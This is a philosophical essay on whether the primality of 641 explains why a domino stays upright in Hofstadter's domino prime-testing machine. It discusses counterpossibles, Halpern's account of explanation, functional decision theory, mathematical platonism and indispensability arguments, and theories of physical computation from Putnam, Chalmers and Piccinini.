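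"If 641 had been composite, the divisor stretch would have fallen" sounds much better than "if 641 had been composite, it would have rained", most likely because of the machine's layout. The builder arranged the loops so that the divisor stretch falls whenever one of the trial divisors divides the length of the row. Anyone can check this rule with 649 or 650 dominoes, and the first counterpossible merely extends it to a case that cannot arise. No such rule connects the factors of 641 with the rain. A follower of Williamson could accept all of this and say that the rule is the informative truth and the counterpossible is a loose way of expressing it.

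One might also doubt that the altered arithmetic is still about the same things. Multiplication* is a legitimate operation on ordinary numbers, so perhaps we have only given "composite" a new meaning. Baron and colleagues reply with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes. Mathematicians have long considered what would follow if it were true or if it were false, although one of these has to be impossible. In both cases they were considering the hypothesis itself, not some other claim with the same name. The reply is convincing, but it depends on the fact that mathematicians don't know whether the hypothesis is true.

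### Explaining to someone who doesn't know

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, makes that kind of ignorance part of his definition of explanation. He thinks that what counts as an explanation depends on what the person asking already knows. If you know that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos for years, hearing it again won't explain why he has lung cancer. A person looking at a 200-digit number can reasonably wonder whether it is prime, but under the usual definitions everyone already knows all of mathematics, because mathematical facts hold in every possible model of the world.

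Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, therefore adds impossible causal models to those the person cannot rule out. A causal model consists of variables and equations that show how some variables determine others, and in an impossible model a variable such as "this number is prime" has the wrong value. An explanation then has to meet these conditions:

1. In every model the person considers possible, making the explanation true makes the fact true.
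2. In every such model where the explanation and the fact both hold, some part of the explanation is a cause of the fact, or belongs to one. In the simplest case, this means that the fact would not have held if that part had been different.
3. The explanation contains nothing superfluous.
4. The explanation and the fact hold together in at least one of the models.
5. Learning the fact does not already tell the person that the explanation is true. Without this, Halpern calls the explanation trivial.

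He applies the definition to the question of why 4373 is a sum of two squares. According to a theorem of Fermat's, an odd prime is a sum of two squares if and only if it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Suppose someone knows the theorem and sees that 4373 is 4 × 1093 + 1, but doesn't know whether 4373 is prime. If it is composite, she can't tell from the remainder whether it is a sum of two squares, because some composite numbers with remainder 1 are, such as 25 (16 + 9), and others, such as 33, are not. She therefore has to consider models of both kinds.

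"4373 is prime and leaves remainder 1" meets every condition. It guarantees the result, by the theorem. The remainder also counts as a cause, because a prime with a different remainder would not have been a sum of two squares. Both parts are needed, because the remainder doesn't guarantee the result if 4373 is composite, and primality doesn't count as a cause in models where a composite 4373 would also have been a sum of two squares.

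Another answer to the question is that 62² + 23² = 3844 + 529 = 4373. This proves the result but fails the second condition. If those two squares had not added up to 4373, the number would still have been prime with remainder 1 when divided by 4, so by Fermat's theorem some other pair of squares would have. Halpern allows that the sum can be a good partial explanation, depending on how likely the person considers the models in which it would have made a difference.

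His method extends naturally to the domino computer, although he doesn't apply it to physical events of this kind. Suppose several people have counted 641 dominoes in the row and want to know why the divisor stretch is standing, but are unsure of different things.

| Who is asking | What they are unsure of | What meets the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A builder who trusts the machine | whether 641 is prime | "641 is prime", but trivially |
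| A builder who suspects that a jam is holding the stretch up | whether 641 is prime, and whether there is a jam | "641 is prime" |
| The bystander | whether 641 is prime, and what the machine does | "The machine tests for primality, and 641 is prime" |
| A mathematician who knows that 641 is prime | what the machine does | "The machine tests for primality, and 641 is prime" |

The builder trusts her machine, so she can infer from the upright domino that 641 is prime. Her colleague can't, because he doesn't know whether the machine jammed, and a jam would have kept the domino up even if 641 had been composite. For him, "there is a jam" also meets the conditions, so he must inspect the machine to decide between the two explanations. The bystander needs the longer answer because he can't rule out that the machine is an adder, in which case the primality of 641 wouldn't guarantee that the domino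 stays up.

Kasirzadeh had already objected to interpreting these conditionals by what an individual considers possible, because she thinks a scientific explanation should not be correct for one person and incorrect for another. The table suggests a partial defence of that interpretation. The people in it need to be told different amounts about the same machine, which works the same way whatever they know. Halpern's definition is a good guide to what we should tell the bystander.

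But ignorance is only part of the answer. The mathematician in the last row knows that 641 is prime, yet the claim still belongs in her explanation, because the second condition concerns what the domino would have done if 641 were not prime. Her model must therefore contain an equation for a case she knows to be impossible. The same is true of Halpern's own example, where the person knows the remainder of 4373 and the definition requires us to change it. So he too needs some counterpossibles to be false. His equations for the impossible cases come from general truths, such as Fermat's theorem, just as the equation for the dominoes comes from the builder's rule.

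### Two calculators and one sum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, gave a different reason for putting mathematical facts into causal models. He was working on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Someone has examined both devices completely but hasn't worked out the answer.

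Suppose she has heard that it is either 56,088 or 56,808 and thinks these equally likely. She knows that both calculators work, so as soon as she sees 56,088 on Mars, she will be sure that Venus shows the same number. But in an ordinary causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. If she knows everything about the causes of two events, and neither event affects the other, then learning about one should tell her nothing more about the other. This leads to the absurd conclusion that she should treat the two displays like separate coin tosses, with a probability of one half that they show different numbers.

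Yudkowsky's solution is to add a node to the graph for the result of the abstract computation, with an arrow to each display. The node stands for something an observer is still unsure of after examining every part of both machines. With this node, the graph correctly predicts that the displays will match.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use this idea to give advice in *Functional Decision Theory*. In one case, you and a twin who reasons exactly as you do sit in separate rooms, and each of you must cooperate or defect. You each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever your twin does, you gain $1,000 by defecting, and your choice has no effect on hers. Yudkowsky and Soares still recommend cooperating, because you and your twin, like the two calculators, follow the same procedure. They advise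 asking what would happen if that procedure had a different result.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this question is a counterpossible, since logic determines the result of a given procedure with given inputs. They describe the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning as the main drawback of their functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory. They would like an operation that takes any logical sentence and describes how things would be if it were true, but they don't know how to define one. So they assume that the person choosing already has a graph showing what depends on which logical facts. They say that how to construct this graph is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The theory therefore assumes the kind of dependence that we wanted to establish between the domino and the primality of 641.

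The argument about the calculators doesn't establish it either. Someone who instantly saw every consequence of what she knew could work out each display from that calculator's parts, and would not need the extra node. The graph includes the node because its user's reasoning is limited. Yudkowsky said that our uncertainty about computations behaves like a cause, and he warned against reading the node as an abstract object that acts on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares also take no position on what computations are.

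The probabilities also don't determine the direction of the arrows. The displays would be correlated in exactly the same way if one arrow ran from the Mars display to the abstract result and another from the abstract result to the Venus display. We reject that graph because we already believed, before drawing it, that a calculator on Mars doesn't determine what 123 × 456 is.

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a case in which ignorance matters less. If two calculators on opposite sides of the universe gave the same answers, we might conclude that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, and look to mathematical structures to explain the agreement. Suppose one domino computer is on Mars and another, with a quite different layout, is on Venus. A person with complete physical histories of both could predict every result without a node for arithmetic. She could still ask why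 the machines agree about all 817 inputs from 24 to 840. They agree because both layouts respond to divisors, and a number has the same divisors on both planets. She would need this explanation even if she were certain of everything, but it comes from the layouts and number theory, and the probabilities in Yudkowsky's graph add nothing to it.

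## Does the example show that numbers are real?

David Deutsch thinks it does. In chapter 5 of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he defends Hofstadter's answer against reductionists and uses it as evidence about what exists. His rule is that we should regard an entity as real if our best explanation of something refers to it, and stop believing in it if our best explanation denies that it exists. By this rule, there is no force of gravity, because general relativity explains falling by the curvature of spacetime instead. By the same rule, primality is real, because the best explanation of the upright domino refers to it. Deutsch concludes that abstractions are real and affect physical things in whatever way the explanation requires.

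Deutsch prepares for this with two other examples. One is a copper atom at the tip of the nose of Winston Churchill's statue in Parliament Square, London. The atom is there because Churchill was prime minister and helped to win a war, because people honour such leaders with statues, and because sculptors traditionally use bronze, which contains copper. A vast calculation from some earlier state of the solar system might predict the atom's path from the mine to the smelter to the sculptor's studio. Deutsch says this would explain nothing, because anyone who had the calculation would still need to discover ideas such as leadership and war to work out why the motions of all the atoms involved tended to put copper in that spot.

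This is good evidence that some explanations need higher-level ideas, but not that numbers exist. Wars and traditions occur at particular times and places and involve people made of atoms, so one can believe in them without believing in anything outside space and time.

The other example, a chess program, comes closer. Deutsch says that if your computer beats you at chess, the program, not the silicon, has beaten you. The same program was once in the programmers' brains, then in the radio waves that carried it to you, and then in the computer's memory. That history explains how the program reached you, but not why it won. A sceptic could accept all this and still say that a program is only a pattern that its copies share. That is harder to say of 641, which would have been prime even if nobody had ever collected 641 things.

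Deutsch also corrects Hofstadter's suggestion that primality might be the only explanation. He replies that the physical explanation is true as well, and that we need the physics of the dominoes to explain why prime numbers are relevant to that particular arrangement. He thinks the example shows that primality must be part of any *full* explanation. This is more careful and much easier to defend than the claim in his Physics World review of Hofstadter's book that the primality answer is the most fundamental one.

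Deutsch still thinks the example refutes reductionism about abstractions, because the theory of prime numbers is not part of physics. It describes numbers, of which there are infinitely many. One could try to limit the theory to small numbers, but he says it would then be so full of arbitrary restrictions that it would explain very little.

Deutsch admits that prime numbers are not physical objects we could encounter, and that his argument doesn't establish what abstractions exist *as*. These concessions make his conclusion weaker than it sounds. If the explanation requires only that 641 has no divisors other than 1 and itself, then saying that primality "affects" the domino just means that this fact belongs in the explanation.

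### The indispensability argument

Philosophers of mathematics have debated a similar argument since the 1960s. Its usual conclusion is *platonism*, the view that numbers and other mathematical objects exist outside space and time. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam originated it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version by Mark Colyvan, which runs roughly as follows:

1. We should believe in all the entities that are indispensable to our best scientific theories, and in no others.
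2. Mathematical entities are indispensable to those theories.
3. So we should believe in mathematical entities.

The argument assumes that evidence supports a theory as a whole, so an experiment that confirms a theory of electrons also confirms the mathematics in it. Many philosophers doubt this. Joseph Melia, for example, thought that scientists could use numbers without believing in them. Someone might count apples and pears, conclude that there are more apples, and then add that numbers don't exist. Colyvan replied that nobody can coherently use numbers to explain a result and then deny that they exist. Melia agreed that clear cases in which numbers were useful in the same way as atoms and electrons would be a reason to believe in numbers.

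Alan Baker, who introduced the cicada example, rebuilt the argument around such cases:

1. We ought to believe in whatever is indispensable to the explanations that our best scientific theories give.
2. Mathematical objects are indispensable to some of those explanations.
3. So we ought to believe in mathematical objects.

Baker's version is based on particular explanations, not whole theories. It relies on inference to the best explanation, as when people believe in electrons because electrons would explain what they observe. Deutsch's rule is close to Baker's first premise, but Baker concludes only that numbers exist, not that they affect anything.

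The domino computer avoids one objection to the cicada example. The philosopher Sorin Bangu objected that Baker assumes what he is trying to prove, because he sets out to explain why the cicadas' life cycle is a *prime* number of years. Anyone who doubts that numbers exist will doubt that there is any such fact. With the dominoes, the bystander only points at one and asks why it never falls, and numbers come in only with the answer. No scientific theory describes Hofstadter's imaginary machine, but an ordinary computer that tests for primes would serve just as well.

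### Explaining the domino without numbers

The main objection to Baker's second premise is that numbers only *index*, or label, physical facts. A thermometer reading of 20 picks out a physical state of the room, but nobody thinks the number 20 keeps the room warm. Melia, Chris Daly, Simon Langford and Juha Saatsi have defended versions of this objection.

Baker explains the cicadas' life cycles using the theorem that prime periods coincide with other periods as rarely as possible. Saatsi (2014), in *On the ‘Indispensable Explanatory Role’ of Mathematics*, replaces the theorem with a fact about time: of the periods between 14 and 18 years, the 17-year period coincides least with others. He uses numerals only to specify lengths of time, and the conclusion about cicadas still follows.

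Daly and Langford add that it is arbitrary to measure life cycles in years. Seventeen years is also 204 months, and 204 is not prime. Baker and Colyvan answer that biologists use years because they are an appropriate unit for biological development. The objection doesn't apply to the dominoes, because they come in whole pieces. If the wave passes four dominoes a second, it takes 160.25 seconds to travel along the row, but the row has 641 dominoes whatever unit of time we use.

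We can restate the domino explanation by saying that the 641 dominoes in the input row cannot be laid out in a rectangle with more than one row and more than one column. Here "641" is only an adjective describing the dominoes, and we could avoid it by pointing at them and saying that *these* cannot form such a rectangle. A logician could also say that there is a domino, and another one, and so on, and no more after the last. Written out in full, this would take 205,120 clauses to say that no two of them are the same domino, but it would not refer to any number as an object.

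The restatement also explains what the machine does. Each lap of the wave around a loop marks off a stretch of the input row as long as the loop. If a wave finished a lap just as the last input domino fell, its laps would have divided the whole row into equal stretches, which would form a rectangle when laid side by side. These dominoes cannot form a rectangle, so no wave finished a lap at that moment, and the divisor stretch stayed standing.

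It would be hard to improve on this as an explanation of Hofstadter's machine, and it doesn't require anyone to believe in numbers.

### What if the input is in binary?

Suppose another builder makes a machine that takes its input in binary, where the digits stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, counting from the right. The number 641 is then written 1010000001, which is 512 + 128 + 1. Each digit has two lines, one that falls for 0 and one that falls for 1, as Stevens recommended for domino circuits. Both 641 and 649, which is 1010001001, have ten digits, so each enters the machine as ten signals. The input for 641 has no row of 641 things, and its ten signals could form a rectangle of two rows of five.

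This machine can test whether 7 divides 641 without counting to 641. It reads the binary digits from left to right and stores a remainder between 0 and 6. For each digit, it doubles the remainder, adds the digit, and subtracts 7 if the result is 7 or more. At the end, a remainder of 0 would mean that 7 divides the input.

Someone who wants to avoid numbers can still talk about rectangles, but the dominoes in them have to be imaginary. The imaginary pile starts empty. For each digit, it doubles, then gains one more domino if the digit is 1. The table shows how the pile would grow, alongside the remainder the machine actually stores.

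| Digit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary pile | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 641 |
| Stored remainder | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

At every step, the remainder is what would be left if someone took as many groups of seven as possible from the pile. The final pile could not be arranged in a rectangle, so no trial division can end with a remainder of 0, and the divisor stretch stays standing.

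This is correct, but it is no longer a plain physical explanation. In Hofstadter's machine, the dominoes that couldn't form a rectangle were on the floor, and the length of their row determined when the last one fell. Here the explanation refers to dominoes that somebody *could* have laid out, and for large inputs even that is impossible. A 200-digit number needs fewer than 700 pairs of input lines, but a pile of dominoes equal to the number itself would have far more pieces than there are atoms in the observable universe. People who find numbers mysterious may find facts about impossibly large piles of dominoes just as mysterious.

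They could instead describe only the signals, saying that each of the nine trial divisions ended with a remainder other than 0. That explains this run, but not why the machine gives the same result for 1010000001 and 1010000011 (643) and a different one for 1010001001 (649).

The binary machine therefore strengthens Baker's own reply to the objection, which is that explanations without numbers are less general. The reply is weak if we consider only rows, because the fact about rectangles applies to a row of any length. Saatsi likewise says that his fact about time extends naturally to other periods. The reply is much stronger when we ask why the two machines always agree. "The input was a prime number" applies to both a row of dominoes and a pattern of signals, and the two have no obvious physical property in common that would explain the agreement.

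### Is being indispensable enough?

Suppose the best explanation of both machines can't do without numbers. Saatsi argues that this still wouldn't show that numbers exist, because something can be indispensable to an explanation in two ways. A fact has a *thick* explanatory role if the outcome depends on it. Something has a *thin* role if it only helps us to grasp or represent whatever has the thick role. Only a thick role gives us a good reason to believe in something.

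His best example also counts against Deutsch's rule. Newton's theory explains the orbits of the planets, although there is no gravitational force. It succeeds because it is right about what the orbits depend on, such as the masses of the planets and their distances from the sun. So an explanation can be good even if something it mentions doesn't exist. Deutsch can answer that Newton's explanation is no longer the best one, and that he expects our best explanations to contain mistakes. That is fair, but anyone following his rule in 1800 would have had to believe in the force. Saatsi thinks it would have been a mistake to infer that the force exists from the theory's explanatory success, even if Einstein had never replaced the theory.

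Baker and Colyvan object that such distinctions put a philosophical theory ahead of scientific practice, since scientists who use number theory in their explanations don't distinguish the parts that explain from the parts that represent. Saatsi replies that scientific practice doesn't show which role the numbers have. He admits that one could use the same argument to say that electrons and quarks have only a thin role. Anyone who believes in quarks therefore needs a further reason, and he suggests it might be that ordinary matter is made of them. This reason would not help a platonist, because dominoes are not made of numbers.

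Aidan Lyon tried to show that mathematics has what Saatsi calls a thick role. He adapted Jackson and Pettit's idea of a program explanation, in which a property ensures that some cause or other will be present. Lyon argued that a detailed history of the cicadas leaves out the fact that they would have ended up with cycles of 13 or 17 years even if the details had been different. He thought that explaining this fact requires mentioning that the numbers are prime, and so that mathematics itself helps ensure the outcome.

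Saatsi answers that Lyon shows only that we need to mention primes, not how a number could ensure anything physical. The connection is clear in Jackson and Pettit's example of the cracked flask, because the water's temperature consists in the motion of its molecules. Lyon describes no similar connection between a number and an insect. *An Extra-Mathematical Program Explanation of Color Experience* proposes a counterexample from colour perception.

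Saatsi seems to be right about the dominoes, because a property of the row, not the number 641 itself, ensures that the divisor stretch stays up.

A more recent proposal, in Fraser's *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* (2026), gives mathematics a larger role than a label but still doesn't make the domino depend on it. The puzzle is that explanations tell us what things depend on, and mathematics sometimes explains physical facts, yet physical facts don't seem to depend on mathematics. Fraser's solution is that a theorem can link a puzzling fact to one we already understand. If the second fact guarantees the first, then whatever brought about the second also brought about the first.

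This works for the binary machine without any imaginary dominoes. We already understand why the machine was dividing 641, because an operator set the input lines and the machine was in working order. The puzzling fact is that every division left a remainder. Since 641 is prime, a machine that correctly divides it by smaller numbers above 1 must always get a remainder. So the puzzling fact depends on the operator and the mechanism, just as the familiar one does. We need the theorem to see this, but the domino does not depend on the theorem.

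Fraser's account leaves open what makes the theorem true. Mary Leng, a philosopher who regards mathematical objects as useful fictions, thinks an explanation needs only truths about what follows logically from a mathematical theory's assumptions, provided they are true of the physical system. A row of dominoes comes close to satisfying the usual assumptions of arithmetic, because it has a first member and each domino except the last has a next one. But those assumptions require every number to have a next one, and the row ends at the 641st domino. Leng would need either an arithmetic that stops somewhere, which Deutsch would call arbitrary, or facts about further dominoes that someone could have added to the row.

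The example also may not require infinitely many numbers. Pincock, in *Mathematics and Explanation*, accepts that there are genuine mathematical explanations but denies that they support the existence of mathematical objects by inference to the best explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his worries is that simple facts need only simple mathematics, which is easy to reinterpret without mathematical objects. Nine divisions are enough to explain why the domino stands. Deutsch may be right that the best *theory* of primes is about an infinite set, but the upright domino is evidence for only a tiny part of that theory.

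### Can a row of dominoes be prime?

Franklin's *Aristotelian Realist Philosophy of Mathematics* rejects an assumption that both sides have shared so far, that if mathematics is about anything, it is about objects outside space and time. On his view, which he traces to Aristotle, physical things can have mathematical properties, just as they can have colours and shapes. A row of dominoes can be prime, in the sense that nobody can rearrange it into a rectangle. Marc Lange has adopted a similar view because it explains how mathematical facts can be relevant to physical ones. He also concludes from it that Baker's second premise is false, since the explanation refers to mathematical properties but not to mathematical objects.

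This view suits Hofstadter's machine well. The contingent claim that the number of dominoes put in was prime describes a property of the row, which it would have lost if someone had added eight dominoes. The arithmetical claim that 641 is prime means that any collection of 641 things has that property. Both claims are about things like dominoes, so there is no need to explain how a number outside space and time could make a difference to them.

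It does not solve every problem. Fraser points out that a physical system can change its mathematical properties, but nobody can intervene on a number, even one that physical things possess. We can turn a row of 641 objects into a row of 649, but we can't find out what would happen if 641 objects could form a rectangle.

The binary machine is also harder for an Aristotelian to describe. The pattern of ten signals has mathematical properties of its own, such as having three 1s, but it represents a prime number only if we read it in a particular way. Read from right to left, the same ten digits represent 517, which is 11 × 47.

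## What makes it true that the dominoes test for primality?

"Because 641 is prime" explains why the domino stays upright only if the network really tests for primality. If someone put 641 dominoes into an adder, some domino might stay up there too, but not because 641 is prime. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out *implementation*. If implementation depended only on how an onlooker chose to interpret the dominoes, so would the explanation.

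### Pairing physical states with abstract ones

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam gave one of the earliest accounts of implementation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the *simple mapping account*. On this account, a physical system implements a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that, whenever the computation's rule leads from one state to another, the system goes from a physical state paired with the first to one paired with the second.

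The loop for 7 is a simple example. We can pair its states with those of an abstract counter that goes from 0 to 6 and then starts again at 0. The counter's 0 corresponds to the wave at its starting point, 1 to the wave one domino further on, and so on. On every beat the wave moves one domino and the counter advances one step. After 641 beats the wave is four dominoes past the start and the counter is at 4, the remainder when 641 is divided by 7.

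Such pairings are too easy to find. The encyclopedia describes a rock that warms by three degrees in the morning sun, one degree at a time. If we pair its four successive temperatures with 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock goes through the same sequence as an electronic gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output fed back as its next input. By the simple mapping account, the rock implements that gate.

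### Can a rock test 641?

Putnam later turned this weakness into a general argument against the view that to have a mind is to run the right program. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary object exposed to its surroundings implements every finite automaton that takes no inputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state follows each one.

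Putnam starts from the claim that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences such as gravity and radiation keep changing it. He divides the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 into one-minute stages and chooses an automaton that alternates between states A and B. He defines one physical state as being as the rock was in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and pairs it with A. He defines another from the remaining three minutes and pairs it with B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

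The same trick turns the rock into a prime tester. Suppose a program divides 641 by each of the nine primes up to 23 and then outputs "prime". We can pair each of these ten steps with one minute of the rock's morning.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program. If that is right, the dominoes do test for primality, but so does the floor they stand on, and the fact that the dominoes test for primality can't explain why one of them stays up.

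### Runs that never happened

The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that Putnam's rock does not implement the automaton, because the pairing covers only what the rock happened to do. A system implements an automaton only if it *would* go into the right next state, however it had come to be in its present one. Chalmers does not object that "as in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute" is an unnatural state, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

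The rock fails in two ways. First, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have gone through different physical states, which Putnam's pairing doesn't cover. Second, an automaton's rule usually covers many states that don't occur in a given run. The rock has a *trace* of the computation, meaning the list of states from one run, but nothing in it corresponds to the rest of the rule.

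The dominoes do better on both counts. If someone had put in 649, the divisor stretch would have toppled. What happened to the rock that morning doesn't determine what it would have done with 649, and it isn't clear what would count as giving a rock that number.

Chalmers then raises a problem for his own reply. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which runs through its states reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays at any setting someone gives it. The dial's unused settings can stand for the states that the run didn't reach. He proves that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, even if implementation also requires the right transitions in runs that never happened. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to be interesting, since their states follow one another without branching.

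Adding inputs to the definition helps, but not enough. Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. Suppose the first machine also has a dial and a memory that records every input. Each sequence of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, so we can pair that state with whatever state the second machine would have reached. By the definition, the first machine is then testing for primes, which Chalmers admits is hard to believe.

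To fix this, he requires the system to have parts. He defines a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of values, one for each component. In a physical implementation, each component must occupy its own region, and the components must affect one another as the rule specifies. The domino computer is a good example. After 641 beats, the positions of the waves on its nine loops form the list 1, 2, 1, 4, 3, 4, 12, 14, 20. Because each loop varies independently, the loops can produce all 223,092,870 possible lists with only a hundred positions in total. A mechanic could move the wave on the loop for 7 back by one domino, leave the other eight alone, and predict what would happen. The lazy machine's memory has no parts that work like this.

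The old trick would still work for a system in which every part recorded the state of every other part at each step. But a system with three such parts would triple in size at every step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers thinks that even such a system doesn't really implement the computation, but he leaves it to others to explain why.

Some critics have retreated to weaker claims. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues only that over a limited time every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir (2012) argues that theories meant to block Putnam's result still leave room for a weaker version of it. Researchers have also proved a related triviality result about finding algorithms in neural networks. Bishop's claim may matter a great deal for minds if a mind depends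 only on what actually happens in a brain. It matters less for the domino, because a trace of the run with 641 can't explain why the domino would have fallen with 649.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another way to exclude the rock, proposed by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini. They require that we can learn exactly as much about the course of the computation from a physical state as from the abstract state paired with it. The rock fails because we can tell from its temperature whether it is at its first 0 or its second, which we can't tell from the symbol 0. With the dominoes, once we know where the waves are, we learn nothing more about the remainders from the weight of a particular domino. This is close to Woodward's idea that details become irrelevant to an outcome once the value of a coarser variable is fixed.

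### Does a computation need an observer?

Searle expected a better definition to exclude his wall, but he didn't think it would solve the deeper problem. In his view, physical states become computational only when somebody interprets them, just as a naturally occurring object shaped like a chair would be a chair only for someone who used it as one. Chalmers replies that an observer can choose which of several computational descriptions to use, but that the choice doesn't make the descriptions true.

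The answer to the bystander's question doesn't depend on who is right about this. Somebody has to decide that an upright divisor stretch will *mean* "prime", but the input row contains 641 dominoes, and every wave is partway through a lap when the last one falls, regardless of any such decision. Those facts are enough to keep the domino up, whether or not we call what happened a computation.

Piccinini tries to distinguish computers from rocks without appealing to meanings or observers. On his *mechanistic account*, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have functions, and whose function as a whole is to process something according to a rule. The rule must concern only differences between portions of what the machine processes, so that the same rule could apply to a different material. A rock isn't a computer because its parts don't have the function of processing anything according to such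 a rule.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one advantage of this account is that it allows for *miscomputation*. Suppose the input is 641 and a leaking signal topples the divisor stretch, wrongly indicating that 641 has a divisor. If a computation is just a pattern of causes, the machine has correctly computed some other mathematical function. Piccinini can say, as any observer would, that the machine got 641 wrong, but only if the dominoes have a function that they can fail to perform.

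### The answers at Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist, proposed explaining a computing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what algorithm (step-by-step procedure) it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the steps. The answers to the bystander fit these levels neatly.

| Level | What it describes | Answer about the domino |
|---|---|---|
| Task | what the machine computes, and why | The machine tests for primes, and 641 is prime |
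| Algorithm | the procedure | It tried nine divisors, and each left a remainder |
| Material | how the parts carry it out | No junction sent a signal, so nothing struck the domino |

Hofstadter's two replies come from the top and bottom levels of the table, and he leaves out the middle. The omission is easy to miss because, in a machine that always gives the right answer, the top level seems to explain everything. But "because 641 is prime" is not a good explanation for every machine that correctly classes 641 as prime, as two rival machines show.

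### Two other machines that pass 641

Suppose a builder includes only the loops for 2, 3, 5 and 7. This machine passes 641, since division leaves remainders of 1, 2, 1 and 4. It also passes 649, which is 11 × 59, because it has no loop for 11.

Its divisor stretch stays up for 641 because 641 has no factor among those four numbers. The fact that 641 is prime *guarantees* this, since a prime above 7 isn't divisible by any of them, but it doesn't seem to explain it. Similarly, the fact that every light in a house is off guarantees that the hall light is off but doesn't explain why. The hall light being off is part of what makes the general statement true, just as 7 not dividing 641 is part of what makes 641 prime. "Because 641 is prime" is also too specific for this machine, as "because it was scarlet" was for Yablo's pigeon, since 649, which isn't prime, would have left the stretch standing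 too.

The nine-loop machine also checks only a short list of divisors. But for rows of 24 to 840 dominoes, a number is prime exactly when it has none of those nine factors. "It was a prime number" is therefore true of exactly the rows that this machine passes.

The other rival takes its input *n* in binary and checks whether 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by *n*, without ever looking for a divisor. To test 641, it starts with 1 and doubles it 640 times, subtracting 641 whenever the result is 641 or more. A last line of dominoes falls unless the final remainder is 1, so it stands for 641 and falls for 649, which leaves remainder 80.

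According to a theorem of Fermat's, every odd prime passes this test. The proof shows where primality comes in:

1. Double each of the numbers from 1 to 640 and keep the remainders on division by 641. Because 641 is odd, no two remainders are the same, so they are the numbers from 1 to 640 in a different order.
2. The product of the doubled numbers is 2⁶⁴⁰ times the product of the original ones. By step 1, both products leave the same remainder, so 641 divides their difference, which is (2⁶⁴⁰ − 1) × (1 × 2 × … × 640).
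3. A prime that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied. Since 641 divides none of the numbers from 1 to 640, it must divide 2⁶⁴⁰ − 1. So 2⁶⁴⁰ leaves remainder 1.

Step 3 fails for composite numbers. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, and both factors are among the numbers from 1 to 340, so 341 divides the product of those numbers and we can't conclude anything about 2³⁴⁰. But 341 still passes the test. Ten doublings of 1 make 1024, which is 3 × 341 + 1, so the remainder returns to 1 every ten doublings and is therefore 1 after 340.

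| Machine | 641 | 649 | 341 | Composites wrongly passed from 24 to 840 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine loops | passes | fails | fails | 0 |
| Four loops | passes | passes | passes | 49 |
| Doubling | passes | fails | passes | 3 |

A sceptic could also explain the doubling machine's verdict on 641 without primality. Euler found that 641 divides 2³² + 1, so 2⁶⁴ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 641. The remainders therefore return to 1 every 64 doublings, and 640 is ten times 64. This explanation is correct and describes what the machine does, but it doesn't explain why 640 should be a multiple of 64. With 649, the remainders return to 1 every 290 doublings, and 648 is not a multiple of 290. The numbers happen to fit for 341, but Fermat's theorem explains why they must fit for every odd prime.

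So the primality of 641 explains why it passes the doubling test but not why it passes the four-loop test, even though both tests classify it correctly. Proportionality doesn't distinguish the two cases, because each test would also pass at least one composite number. McDonnell's complaint that strict proportionality rules out ordinary causes applies here too.

Whether the dominoes test for primality depends on how the number determines the outcome, which we learn from the algorithm, Marr's middle level. Someone who saw only the run with 641 could not tell the three machines apart. Asking the builders might not help, since the hurried one and the careful one could both sincerely call their machine a prime tester. So before accepting "because 641 is prime", the bystander should ask what the machine does with 649 and 341, and then how it works.

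### Who decides what counts as a breakdown?

The four-loop machine passes 649. That is an error if the machine is a prime tester, but correct if it is a detector of small factors. The American philosopher Saul Kripke thought that nothing physical about a machine could determine which such description is correct.

*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs the argument from a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. "Nultiplication" is an operation that gives the same result as multiplication for numbers below some enormous limit, and zero otherwise. If the limit is larger than any number anyone will ever use, no calculator will ever give an answer that fits multiplication but not nultiplication. So why do we say that calculators multiply? In his book on Wittgenstein, Kripke had asked the same question about people. In Verheggen's summary in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language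 at 40*, a sceptic asks someone who has added only numbers below 57 how she knows that by "+" she meant addition, and not an operation that gives 5 for anything larger.

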